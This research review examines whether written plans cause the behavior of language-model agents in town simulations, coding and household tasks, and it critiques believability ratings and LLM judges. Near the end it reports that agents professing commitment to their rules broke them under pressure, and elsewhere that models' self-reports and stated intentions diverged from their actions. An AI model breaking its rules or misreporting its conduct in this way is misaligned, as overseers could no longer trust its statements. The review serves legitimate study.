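Yu and colleagues replaced the step that breaks a plan down into actions with the stored routines described earlier, and this barely changed GPT-4's rating of the activities. The software reuses a routine only when the new plan is very close to the old one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between their embeddings.

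In the household simulation, which had only one agent and no conversation, this reduced the text the model processed to 3.4% of the original amount. Human judges counted 53.3% of tasks as completed, compared with 42.6% before, so the agent evidently didn't need new instructions each time it repeated a task.

The model still wrote the plan, however, and the software used the stored routine to carry it out, so the plan controlled what the agent did. The agents remained believable without newly written details, but removing those details is a much smaller change than removing planning.

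The details may even have made the characters less convincing. According to Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged the activities as possibly AI-generated mainly because they were too detailed, with an entry for every few minutes. Park and colleagues had added this detail to make the characters' days more realistic, but few people plan something like an afternoon walk to the nearest five minutes.

Desire-driven agents don't plan the hours ahead. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, a character called Alice lives in a four-room house and has 11 desires, including food, sleep, cleanliness, company and joy. Each desire has a current value from 0 to 10, which tends to fall over time, and a desired value. At each step, the model proposes three activities, predicts how each would affect Alice's desires and picks the best.

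GPT-4o judged the desire-driven agents' days more human than those of three other designs in 66% to 85% of comparisons. One of the others generated activity plans from the character's profile, and another kept a prioritized task list. An agent can therefore seem fairly human without a multi-step plan. But planning may not be why the others did worse, because only the desire-driven agent received descriptions of how well Alice's desires were currently satisfied.

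The researchers then added a planner that wrote a plan for the desire-driven agent's next few hours based on its current desires. Over 42 steps, the agent's desires fell slightly further short of their targets with the plan than without it. The researchers suggest that the agent tended to stick to planned activities after its desires had changed, and that it couldn't predict which desires would be most pressing in a few hours' time.

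If the researchers are right, the plan did harm because it influenced the agent's actions. A plan that the agent ignored couldn't have made it slow to respond to hunger. But the difference was small and the researchers report no spread for it, so it may be due to chance. The measure is also less objective than AIvilization's education score, because the model estimated how much each activity satisfied the desires.

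The result for desires is consistent with the CitySim table, where removing needs did more damage than removing the planner. Both results suggest that much of what makes a simulated day convincing can come from an agent's present state and its memory of what it has just done.

So agents can be believable without a newly written plan, and we can't infer from an agent's believability that a plan is organizing its day. This weakens one argument for plans, but it doesn't show that plans do nothing in the systems that have them. Even if agents are believable when they reuse an old plan or respond to circumstances without one, a plan could still affect what an agent does when it follows one.

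A plan stored as text controls what Yu and colleagues' agents do, so changing it would redirect them. The desire-driven agents have no such plan to change. A judge who sees only the resulting day may still find both kinds of agent equally convincing.

The table below lists the main experiments. Where there are two figures, the first is for the unaltered system.

| System | Component removed or replaced | Outcome measured | Judge | Result |
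|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CitySim* | Recursive planning | How human activity, dialogue and mobility seem | GPT-4o | 4.37 → 3.72, 4.23 → 3.85, 4.14 → 3.80 |
| *Project Sid* | Social modules | Occupations, based on stated goals | GPT-4o | Roles became short-lived and alike |
| AIvilization (Fan and colleagues) | Splitting goals into branches and tasks | Education gained | None (game score) | 14.51 points lower without it |
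| *From Narrative to Action* | Written plan, replaced by a random one | Match with real travel diaries | None (statistical comparison) | 0.672 → 0.552 |
| E2Sim (Gong and colleagues) | Creation of new goals | Time slots without a project; consistency | Software records; language model | 1% → 30%; 53.6 → 58.5 |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Reflection | Cooperation in a game | None (count of choices) | Above 90% with six models, none with two |
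| Affordable Generative Agents (Yu and colleagues) | New breakdown of each plan, replaced by stored routines | How human activities seem | GPT-4 | 3.13 → 3.21 |
| Desire-driven agents | None; researchers added a multi-step plan | Unsatisfied desires | Language model's estimates | Slightly worse with the plan |

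## What believability ratings measure

The studies of Smallville, CitySim, Affordable Generative Agents and the desire-driven agents all rely at least partly on judges' ratings of how believable or human the agents seemed. A plan can raise such a rating without changing what the agent does.

### How often researchers rely on judgment

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behavior, and examined how the researchers had checked that their simulations represented what they were meant to. Fifteen papers relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their primary method. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), specifies that subjective assessment was the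 only primary technique in those 22.

The review's "subjective" category includes ratings, but also cases where researchers argue that their agents show a familiar social pattern, such as an echo chamber, without measuring it against data. Comparison with familiar patterns was a main technique in 14 papers, judgment by experts, online workers or language models in 12, and comparison with human data in 12. Some papers had more than one main technique. One person did all the classifying, and the search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover the simulations from 2026.

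The reviewers' main complaint is that researchers often check something other than what their simulation is for. For example, they might simulate a social network to learn how a ranking algorithm affects debate, but check only whether the posts read like human posts. The algorithm's effect would depend much more on when users share posts and reply to each other. Smallville's interviews have a similar weakness as a test of schedules.

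### Producing a pattern and showing what produces it

Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, take this example from the philosopher Carl Craver. A simulation can likewise produce the right pattern in the wrong way, so they propose a scale that separates producing a pattern from showing how it arises:

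- **Level 0:** The simulation has no specified pattern to reproduce. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.
- **Level 1:** The researchers define a pattern, and the simulation produces it. A simulation supported only by believability ratings belongs here.
- **Level 2:** The researchers add a hypothesis about which parts of the simulation produce the pattern and what those parts stand for. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, a mild preference for similar neighbors is enough to divide a city.
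- **Level 3:** The researchers add evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could have counted against it. One example is a model of the population of an Arizona valley from 800 to 1350, which uses harvests reconstructed from tree rings and soil.

Park and colleagues' claim about plans reaches at least Level 2, because they propose that planning keeps behavior coherent over time and identify the component responsible. Their interviews also provide some Level 3 evidence for the narrower claim that plan text makes answers more believable, since the judges could have shown no preference for those answers. But the interviews couldn't have counted against the claim that stored plans drive behavior, because the answers led to no actions. If the ratings were the only evidence, that claim would stay at Level 2.

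The released code is better evidence than the judges' ratings. It takes a character's next action from the schedule, and anyone who read it could have found that it didn't. This evidence alone puts the claim at Level 3 for Smallville's enforced schedules, but not for simulations whose plans are only advisory. It also doesn't show that planning makes a character's day coherent, since agents without day plans can have coherent days too.

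Zhao and colleagues designed the scale for models of the outside world, where it can be hard to say what a piece of software represents. The same difficulty arises if someone uses Smallville to argue that real people's days are coherent because people plan as Klaus does, but not if the question is what drives the simulated agents themselves.

The scale is also hard to apply consistently. Two reviewers independently used it to rate 15 papers from Larooij and Törnberg's review, and one put *Generative Agents* at Level 3 while the other put it at Level 1. In a second round, they scored the individual agents separately from the simulation as a whole. Both gave the agents a 3, but for the whole simulation one again gave a 3 and the other a 1 before they settled on 3.

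Across all 15 papers, the raters' agreement in the second round was 0.503 for agents and 0.255 for whole simulations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues concluded that they had defined evidence too broadly, which let papers reach Level 3 whatever the quality of their evidence. A paper rated 3 overall may therefore have weak evidence for one of its claims.

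### Wording, the record and conduct

If an interviewer asks Klaus what he will be doing at 6 p.m., one version of him might say that he will probably be studying, and another that he will be at the library, finishing the part of his paper about rents. A judge might prefer the second answer just because its wording is more specific and sounds more like a particular student. That detail can come from a plan, but a model that has been given information about Klaus's paper can also make it up.

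The judge might instead prefer that answer because it agrees with the record, which Smallville's judges could read. Such agreement is a merit in a character, and putting the plan text in the prompt makes it easier to achieve. But it shows only that the program found the entry and the model used it in the answer.

Whether Klaus behaves coherently depends on how his actions fit together. A judge would have to see more than one action to notice if he ate lunch three times or left the library a minute after arriving.

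| What the judge responds to | What the judge has to see | How a plan could raise the rating without changing any action |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent or specific wording | The answer | By supplying a time, place or detail to mention |
| Agreement with the record | The answer and the stored records | By letting the model repeat an entry that the judge can check |
| Coherent conduct over time | A sequence of actions | It couldn't, if the judge sees only the actions |

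Researchers could separate these influences by showing different judges different material. One group would read only the answers, so it couldn't reward agreement with the schedule. A second group would also read the schedule. If the second group prefers answers written with plans more strongly than the first does, the difference probably comes from checking the answers against the schedule. A third group could watch the characters' actions without reading any answers or plans.

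Critics have mostly worried that wording influences the ratings. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that interview ratings can depend more on whether an answer makes a plausible story than on whether the agent has the preferences it expresses, so a higher score may reflect more polished language. They don't measure the size of this effect, but their argument applies directly to plans, which give the model material for a plausible story about the agent's day.

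Some evidence also suggests that language models' reports about themselves are a poor guide to what they do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 300 questionnaire items about habits such as hedging and adding disclaimers, and repeated each item 30 times. Contreras then compared the answers with people's ratings of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

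The models' self-descriptions were consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-description placed it slightly below average in caution, while people rated it well above average. Agreement between the people and a panel of model judges was much higher, at 0.51.

Generative agents might describe their own future behavior more accurately than these models, which had no stored plans to consult. But consistent interview answers aren't enough to show that they do.

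### When a language model is the judge

A language model that rates another model's output may share that model's tendencies. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the known biases of such raters include preferences for output from their own model family, for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. The preference for the same family is an obvious concern for CitySim, which uses GPT-4o to rate agents run by GPT-4o-mini.

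In an ablation, however, a bias that raises every version's score by the same amount cancels out. If all the versions of CitySim ran on the same model, GPT-4o's preference for models from its own family wouldn't by itself explain why the score fell without the planner. That preference is a bigger problem when researchers compare systems that run on different models.

A judge's bias distorts an ablation when removing a component changes a feature the judge is biased about. Plans tend to add times, places and details to an agent's text. If a judge favors longer descriptions, removing the plan could lower the rating even if the agent still went to the same places.

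Contreras found that model judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This suggests that the judges relied more heavily on length than people did. It doesn't show that they liked long answers, because word count is relevant to wordiness. Model judges can also be biased against detail, as when the GPT-4 judge in Yu and colleagues' study treated too much detail in a schedule as a sign of AI.

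Another of Contreras's results is more worrying for interviews. On a trait called responsiveness, which includes adapting to and engaging with the user, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the model judges' ratings persisted after controlling for length and formatting. The comparison involved only 25 models, so it isn't conclusive, but a model judge might find a simulated character's account of itself convincing for reasons a person wouldn't share.

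Choosing a judge from another model family helps with only part of the problem. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged material generated by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and approved 43% of what the human annotators had rejected. Adding one sentence telling it to be more conservative raised its agreement with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, on a scale like the one Zhao and colleagues used. Expert annotators agreed with one another at 0.724.

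Model judges can also defer to a misleading cue even when they have the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges checking whether an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. Both confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but one had also been given a false assessment attributed to an expert. That judge scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

Seeing an agent's stored plan might also lead judges to rate its behavior as more believable. Researchers could test this by recording a simulated day of an agent that has no plan, writing a plan to match it afterwards, and showing that plan to half the judges. If those judges found the day more believable than the others did, the plan would have raised the rating without causing any of the behavior.

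Human judges are an imperfect standard too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that people also defer to authority and overlook misinformation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* cites research in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more closely than individual people did. Larooij and Törnberg take such results as a warning about untrained human judges, not as a reason to trust models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly tested whether model judges look suitable, a weak test because a model's output can seem coherent even when it is wrong.

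### What ratings can show about planning

Believability ratings can still provide good evidence about planning if the judges see whole sequences of actions. Suppose researchers save a simulated town in the morning and run the day twice from that point, once with plans and once with a reasonable alternative way of choosing actions. Judges watch replays of both days without seeing any plans or interviews. The plans can affect the ratings only by changing what the characters do, so a reliable preference for one version would show that planning changed their behavior.

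Suppose 100 judges each watch a different pair of runs, and 70 prefer the version with plans. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 experiments. Judges might also notice problems that the researchers hadn't thought to measure. For example, a person watching the replay might notice a pharmacist opening his shop after all the customers have gone home, which a program that counts repeated meals would miss.

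Believability ratings are much better at detecting the effect of having a plan at all than the effect of what the plan says. If a new plan sends Klaus to the cafe instead of the library, both days may be equally believable, and the ratings would then stay the same even though the plan determined where he went. Equal ratings therefore don't show that plans have no effect.

Believability is the right goal for some uses of generative agents. Park and colleagues suggest using them in immersive environments and as partners for practicing conversations. In a game, a shopkeeper only needs to convince the player, whether its behavior comes from a schedule or from something else. Someone practicing a difficult conversation needs a partner who reacts plausibly, and the partner's plan for later that afternoon may not matter. If the practice is meant to prepare them for a particular real person, though,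 it also matters how accurately the agent represents that person.

Zhao and colleagues accept that a Level 1 simulation may be good enough for brainstorming and prototyping. They describe a year-long project in which researchers developed simulations with a university's emergency preparedness team. The team doubted the simulations' predictions even when the agents behaved believably. The simulations were still useful because their mistakes reminded the team of things it already knew, such as the need for wheelchair ramps in an evacuation.

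Believability is not enough to predict what would happen under different conditions. Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires a claim about which parts of the simulation cause the outcome. A convincing shopkeeper may be enough for a game designer, but a researcher who wants to know what the shopkeeper would do with a different schedule has to know whether the schedule affects his behavior.

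### Criticisms about plans and criticisms about realism

Critics who ask for tests of mechanism challenge claims that plans cause behavior, while those who ask for comparison with human data mostly challenge the agents' realism. These are separate problems, because an agent could follow its plans exactly and behave unlike any real person, or match human data closely without having a plan.

Larooij and Törnberg want validation evidence that fits the simulation's purpose, comes from human data or established experiments, and holds up over several runs. To test whether plans drive the agents' actions, researchers need evidence that fits that question and enough runs, but they don't need human data.

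Li and Tao's criticism of plausible text applies directly to plans. They point out that many decision processes can produce equally plausible text, and that training a model on stories may improve how it describes its motives without making it act on them. They recommend removing mechanisms, varying one component at a time and including negative controls, which are changes that shouldn't affect the result. They also recommend reporting the whole range of results instead of a few selected runs.

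Their other main criticism is that simulations neglect institutions, incentives and the ways people get information. That omission matters when predicting the effects of a new law, for instance. But a more realistic housing market in Smallville wouldn't show whether Klaus's schedule causes him to go to the library.

Li and colleagues want agents to have explicit networks of beliefs that researchers can change. In their example, based on interviews about surveillance cameras, raising transparency about how the data is used lowers the probability of privacy concerns from 0.7 to 0.3 and of opposition to surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. Researchers could then check whether the agent's position changes as predicted. A simpler check of the same kind is to swap an agent's stored plan and see whether its actions change.

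They also consider the objection that people often invent reasons after acting, so an agent that does the same may be realistic. They reply that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memories, values and ideas about causes. This dispute is mainly about how closely agents should resemble people. Even if inventing reasons is realistic, it would still be worth knowing whether a plan came before the action and affected it. Their proposal to compare agents' belief networks with those of real people also tests realism.

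Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) focus almost entirely on realism in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*. They had a small Llama model imitate posts by politicians and replies by ordinary users on X, in English and German, and compared the results with what those people actually wrote. One of their measures, BLEU, scores the overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

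The model's English replies scored 0.019 with examples in the prompt but no further training, and 0.239 after training on real replies. In German, the same training raised the score only from 0.005 to 0.021. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a simulation's realism in the setting where they intend to use it, since success in one language didn't carry over to the other.

This is a good reason to distrust a simulated social network that nobody has compared with a real one. It isn't direct evidence about plans, because the model was imitating single posts and replies and had no schedule. Human data can help show whether plans cause what agents do when researchers also change the plans, as in the random-plan test in *From Narrative to Action*.

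## Experiments that change a plan or check whether it is followed

Researchers have changed agents' plans much more often in experiments on software repair and household chores than in simulated towns. In most of the repair and chore experiments, the agent can depart from its plan, so the results apply more to the plan text in Smallville's prompts than to Smallville's schedules.

### A standard plan for fixing bugs

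The largest of these experiments, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs in real software. Each agent was a language model running in SWE-agent, a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. SWE-agent also gives the model a standard four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with more tests.

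The researchers ran GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small with this plan, with six variations on it, and with no plan. Software labeled each action with the step it belonged to. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people.

To measure how closely a run matches a plan, Liu and colleagues combine three fractions:

- *Coverage* is the share of the planned steps that the agent carried out at least once.
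- *Order* is the largest number of planned steps that the agent first reached in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned steps.
- *Fidelity* is the number of planned steps divided by the number of different kinds of step in the plan and the run together, so unplanned kinds of step lower it.

The compliance score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

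In one run that didn't fix the bug, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce it before looking at the code. The agent read the relevant files in steps 5 to 7, first tried to patch them at step 8 and began validating at step 10. It carried out all four planned steps, so its coverage is 1. Reproducing, patching and validating came in the planned sequence, but reading the code came too late, so its order is 3/4. If it did nothing outside the plan, its fidelity is 1 and its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

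The score is rather lenient, since an agent that read the code, patched it and stopped would get 0.63 despite leaving out half the plan.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent was following the plan, because the formula gives the same score for the same actions whether or not the agent saw the plan. The standard plan describes how programmers usually work, and models learn from what programmers have written. A model could therefore reproduce a bug before patching it because of its training, much as a simulated pharmacist might go to his counter without consulting his plan. The researchers had to change the plan to test whether the agent was following it.

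### What happened when the plan changed

DeepSeek-R1 performed badly after almost any change. It produced malformed commands on 349 of 497 tasks when the researchers left the reproduction step out of the plan, and on 413 when they only added a summary at the end. We can learn little about planning from its results in those versions, so the table covers the other three models.

| Change to the standard plan | What the agents did | Bugs fixed |
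|---|---|---|
| Removed entirely | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of it; DeepSeek-V3 mostly just read the code and patched it | Fewer, but only slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often than with no plan | Fewer |
| Validation left out | Some validation continued | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
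| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first; Devstral-small read the code before running them | Slightly fewer, with a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Little else changed | About the same |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Devstral-small kept the usual order | Somewhat fewer, except for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely | More |

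Removing the plan measures the effect of its presence, which was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Without the plan, both models still did much of what it prescribed. This result alone could mean that they had ignored the plan when they had it.

The two models probably didn't ignore the plan, because they reproduced bugs less often with a plan that left out this step than with no plan. This comparison doesn't swap one plan for another, since one version had no plan at all, but the behavior changed in line with what the plan left out. A general effect of having some plan in the prompt wouldn't explain why reproduction in particular became rarer.

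It also helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell back on default behavior that included a useful step, which the incomplete plan partly suppressed. The effect varied with the model and the omission, though. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan left out validation, which it tended to skip anyway.

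Even a complete plan did harm on a few bugs. Without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. Much of this was chance, but between 4 and 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between repeated runs. When they read those runs, they found that the agents with a plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept revising their patches to pass it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. This difference would be hard to explain if the plan had not influenced what the agents did. However, Liu and colleagues warn that some of the correct patches may have come from solutions the models had seen in training.

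When the plan was reordered, however, Devstral-small seems to have almost entirely ignored the new order, though it included nearly all the steps. The new plan put patching before reproduction. An agent that kept to the old sequence would have three of its four steps in the right order, for an order score of 0.75. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others.

DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading the code to patching it, as the new plan specified. But it had also done this with no plan, so this is poor evidence that the new plan guided it.

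The plan's text had more effect on whether Devstral-small took a step than on when it did. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents depart from a plan's order when it works less well for them. That seems reasonable here, because reproducing a bug first helps confirm where it is. A model may also follow a plan less closely because somebody else wrote it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning barely changed its decisions, while sentences with the intended meaning that the model had generated in context changed them much more. Tests with handwritten edits can therefore understate how much such text matters.

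Two other results suggest that a plan can help without directing each step. The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small did, yet their performance fell more when the researchers removed it. Their runs became shorter, and they often settled on a patch too soon. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all the models fix more bugs, although it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. In both cases, the plan may have worked partly as a general prompt to keep going and stay on task.

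Compliance and success were only loosely related. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more on bugs they fixed than on bugs they didn't. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less on bugs it fixed, probably because it skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. On a second, harder set of bugs, average compliance was 13% lower, although that comparison used only 31 tasks.

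### Plans that models write for themselves

Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same general plan, whatever the bug. In a generative agent, the model writes a more specific plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this kind of plan on household chores in a text-based simulated home, two sets of web tasks and a set of software bugs. The models were DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4.

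In the advisory version, the model wrote a plan for the task and then chose one action at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program counted the plan's structure as kept if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, even if the agent did other things in between.

The share of runs in which the agents kept the plan's structure ranged from 12% (Gemma 4 fixing bugs) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks). They kept it less often when the plan was long. On household chores, the three models kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

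Part of this decline is arithmetic, because missing one step counts as a failure and longer plans have more steps to miss. If DeepSeek-V4 had a one-in-five chance of missing each step, it would keep about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the six- or seven-step ones. It actually kept 37% and 21%. By the same calculation, Gemma 4's rate on shorter plans predicts that it would keep about 36% of the longer ones, but it kept only 5%.

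The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Evidently it can be hard to decide whether an agent has carried out a step such as "look for a mug".

Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforced the plan's structure. The household results, given as percentages of tasks completed, cover no plan, an advisory plan and four kinds of enforced plan.

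| Planning method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| Advisory plan | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Enforced: fixed list of steps | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Enforced: list revised after each step | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Enforced: subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Enforced: several plans tried, best result chosen | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

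DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 56% when the program held it to one fixed plan. The headline figure of 92% comes from a program that tried several plans and had a judge pick the most promising result, so the rise from 48% to 92% doesn't measure the effect of following a plan alone.

Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. The researchers also gave agents without plans three tries and had the same judge choose among them. The method that tried several plans still did 12 to 38 percentage points better on household chores. But being able to revise, divide or replace a plan seems to have mattered more to DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 than being forced to follow it. Gemma 4 was the exception, going from 15% to 52% when the program enforced a fixed list. For a model that has trouble staying on task, enforcement may provide most of the benefit.

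An advisory plan raised each model's success rate on household tasks by less than five points (top of the table), and all three models did slightly worse with a plan on one set of web tasks. This is probably because the same model wrote the plan and chose the actions, so the plan often listed actions the model would have taken anyway. The standard plan for fixing bugs came from outside the model, which may be why it helped the DeepSeek models more.

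Highly rated plans did not reliably lead to success either. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the household plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time. Its plans in the method that tried several averaged only 2.53. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success never exceeded 0.18. A judge who reads only the schedule of a character in a simulated town may learn equally little about how the character's day will go.

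### Planning first and acting step by step

A language model may be able to write a workable plan and still act as if it had none. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models plan with how well they act on 50 tasks, such as moving hospital patients between beds when each transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. The language models read an ordinary description of each task, while a formal model they could not see determined whether each action was possible and whether the goal had been reached.

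The test had two versions: a model either wrote out a complete plan or acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any point. An impossible action counted as a failure in both. The researchers ran 1,800 attempts with four models, six ways of prompting for a plan and three designs for acting agents.

The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, while the best agent that had to act solved 40%. Both used GPT-4o. Better prompting for the written plans explains part of the gap, but GPT-4o still solved 57.5% when simply asked for a plan.

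Acting step by step should have been no harder than writing a plan, because an agent could have read the task, worked out a plan and then carried it out. Every successful written plan was short enough for this, but the agents mostly committed to actions one by one without planning ahead. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised checking when unsure.

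The systems also rarely noticed when a task was impossible. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognized this in 32 of 360 attempts. Most of the acting agents that missed it continued until they attempted an impossible action.

The researchers deliberately chose models that don't reason at length before answering, so newer models may well do better. But the tested models are more like Smallville's GPT-3.5 than current reasoning models are, and their failures are a reason to doubt that a model given only the hour and a character's memories would work out the rest of the day without writing it down. Smallville avoids this problem by having the model write the day's plan first, which the software then carries out.

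### How quickly a plan's influence fades

Everything that happens after a plan is put in a prompt can weaken the plan's influence. Mehta and Datta tried to measure this by comparing a model's internal states. They had Llama-3.1-70B do 80 household tasks, asked it early on for a step-by-step plan, and then replayed the same actions and observations with and without that exchange. Their measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the internal states in the two replays, so identical states score 0.

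The average difference fell 4.1-fold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell 5.6-fold. In Qwen3, a reasoning model, the difference grew instead, reaching about 0.13 late in the run. The Qwen3 comparison involved only 15 tasks and longer runs, but it shows that the early drop isn't universal.

Besides the differences in length, position and structure, the history without the plan still contains words and actions that the plan influenced, from the first action onward. Mehta and Datta add that these problems can cancel out or add up, so the measured difference isn't even an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content.

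The contamination also allows a less pessimistic reading of the drop. Suppose the plan begins with fetching a potato from the refrigerator. Once the agent has opened the refrigerator and sees a potato, the next step is fairly obvious with or without the plan. The plan's trace could then fade because the plan had already influenced the actions that led the agent there.

In 31 runs that a language model judged to have strayed from the plan, the difference fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first judged departure. But the trace faded quickly in Llama's runs generally, so one would have to compare these runs with ones that stayed on course to know whether fading predicts departures.

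Mehta and Datta also tested the agent with part of its history removed. Llama succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and the last four messages. Keeping the plan exchange as well didn't help, with success at 20.7%. They urge caution about these figures because detailed records of the runs are missing. Still, the agents evidently lost something the plan couldn't replace, probably including what they had already seen and done.

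In another test, putting the plan back into the prompt during household tasks made almost no difference, whereas reminders helped the coding agents. This may be because the coding agents' plan was a general procedure for fixing bugs, which remains relevant for a whole run. The household plans listed objects and places, so they could go out of date as soon as an object turned out to be somewhere else.

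### What agents say they will do

Studies that compare what an agent says with what it later does are closer to the conditions in a simulated town. How much its words and actions differ depends heavily on how much time passes between them.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and state a decision just before acting. When the models gave the decision in a clearly marked line, it contradicted their action in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When Wang used a simple program to find the decision in their free-form reasoning, the apparent contradiction rate was 22% to 26%, because the program often extracted an option the model had mentioned and rejected. Comparing a simulated character's free-form thoughts with its behavior could lead to the same mistake.

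The larger gap was between the reasoning and the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes estimated its chances sensibly, stated that its rule was to raise, and then decided to call because its hand seemed marginal. In 99.5% of the cases where it misapplied its own rule, it chose the more cautious action. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced the share of decisions with this error from 13.9% to 6.8%. So the written rule did influence the model, but a general tendency toward caution sometimes overrode it.

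Even when a stated decision almost always matches the action, the statement may not have caused the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model at many points while it reasoned about its next move through a small maze, and made it choose at once. The move it favored typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could find an explicit statement of the choice, the favored move had almost always stopped changing before the statement, usually hundreds of words or word fragments earlier.

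The statement therefore seems mostly to have reported a choice that earlier reasoning had produced. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the first part of the reasoning from another decision, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text. Similarly, when a character announces that it is going to the library and then walks there, something earlier in the prompt could have caused both the announcement and the walk.

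Over longer periods, statements of intent become less informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, but between 2.9% and 6.2% of them, depending on the model, then broke the rules under pressure. Asking about their commitment didn't help predict which ones would do so, because they all gave much the same answer. The same problem arises with the Smallville characters who expressed interest in Isabella's party but didn't attend.

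The study closest to social simulation, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025), is about trust. Models played characters with different ages, jobs, political views and personalities. Each character received $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return any amount, so sending more showed more trust.

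Before the game, the researchers asked each model how a trait would affect trust, for instance which age groups would be the most trusting. They then compared the model's ranking with how 50 characters played. The figures below are the typical correlations across traits, where −1 would mean one ranking is the reverse of the other. In every row but the first, the model had a ranking in its prompt while it played.

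| Ranking in the character's prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| The model's own, greatly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Llama models acted more consistently with their own stated beliefs when the prompt repeated those beliefs. When the researchers put altered beliefs in the prompt, the characters mostly failed to act on them. An advisory plan would produce much the same pattern if it reinforced what a model was already inclined to do but did little to change it. An experimenter who tested only the models' own beliefs would have overestimated how much the prompt text controlled the characters' actions.

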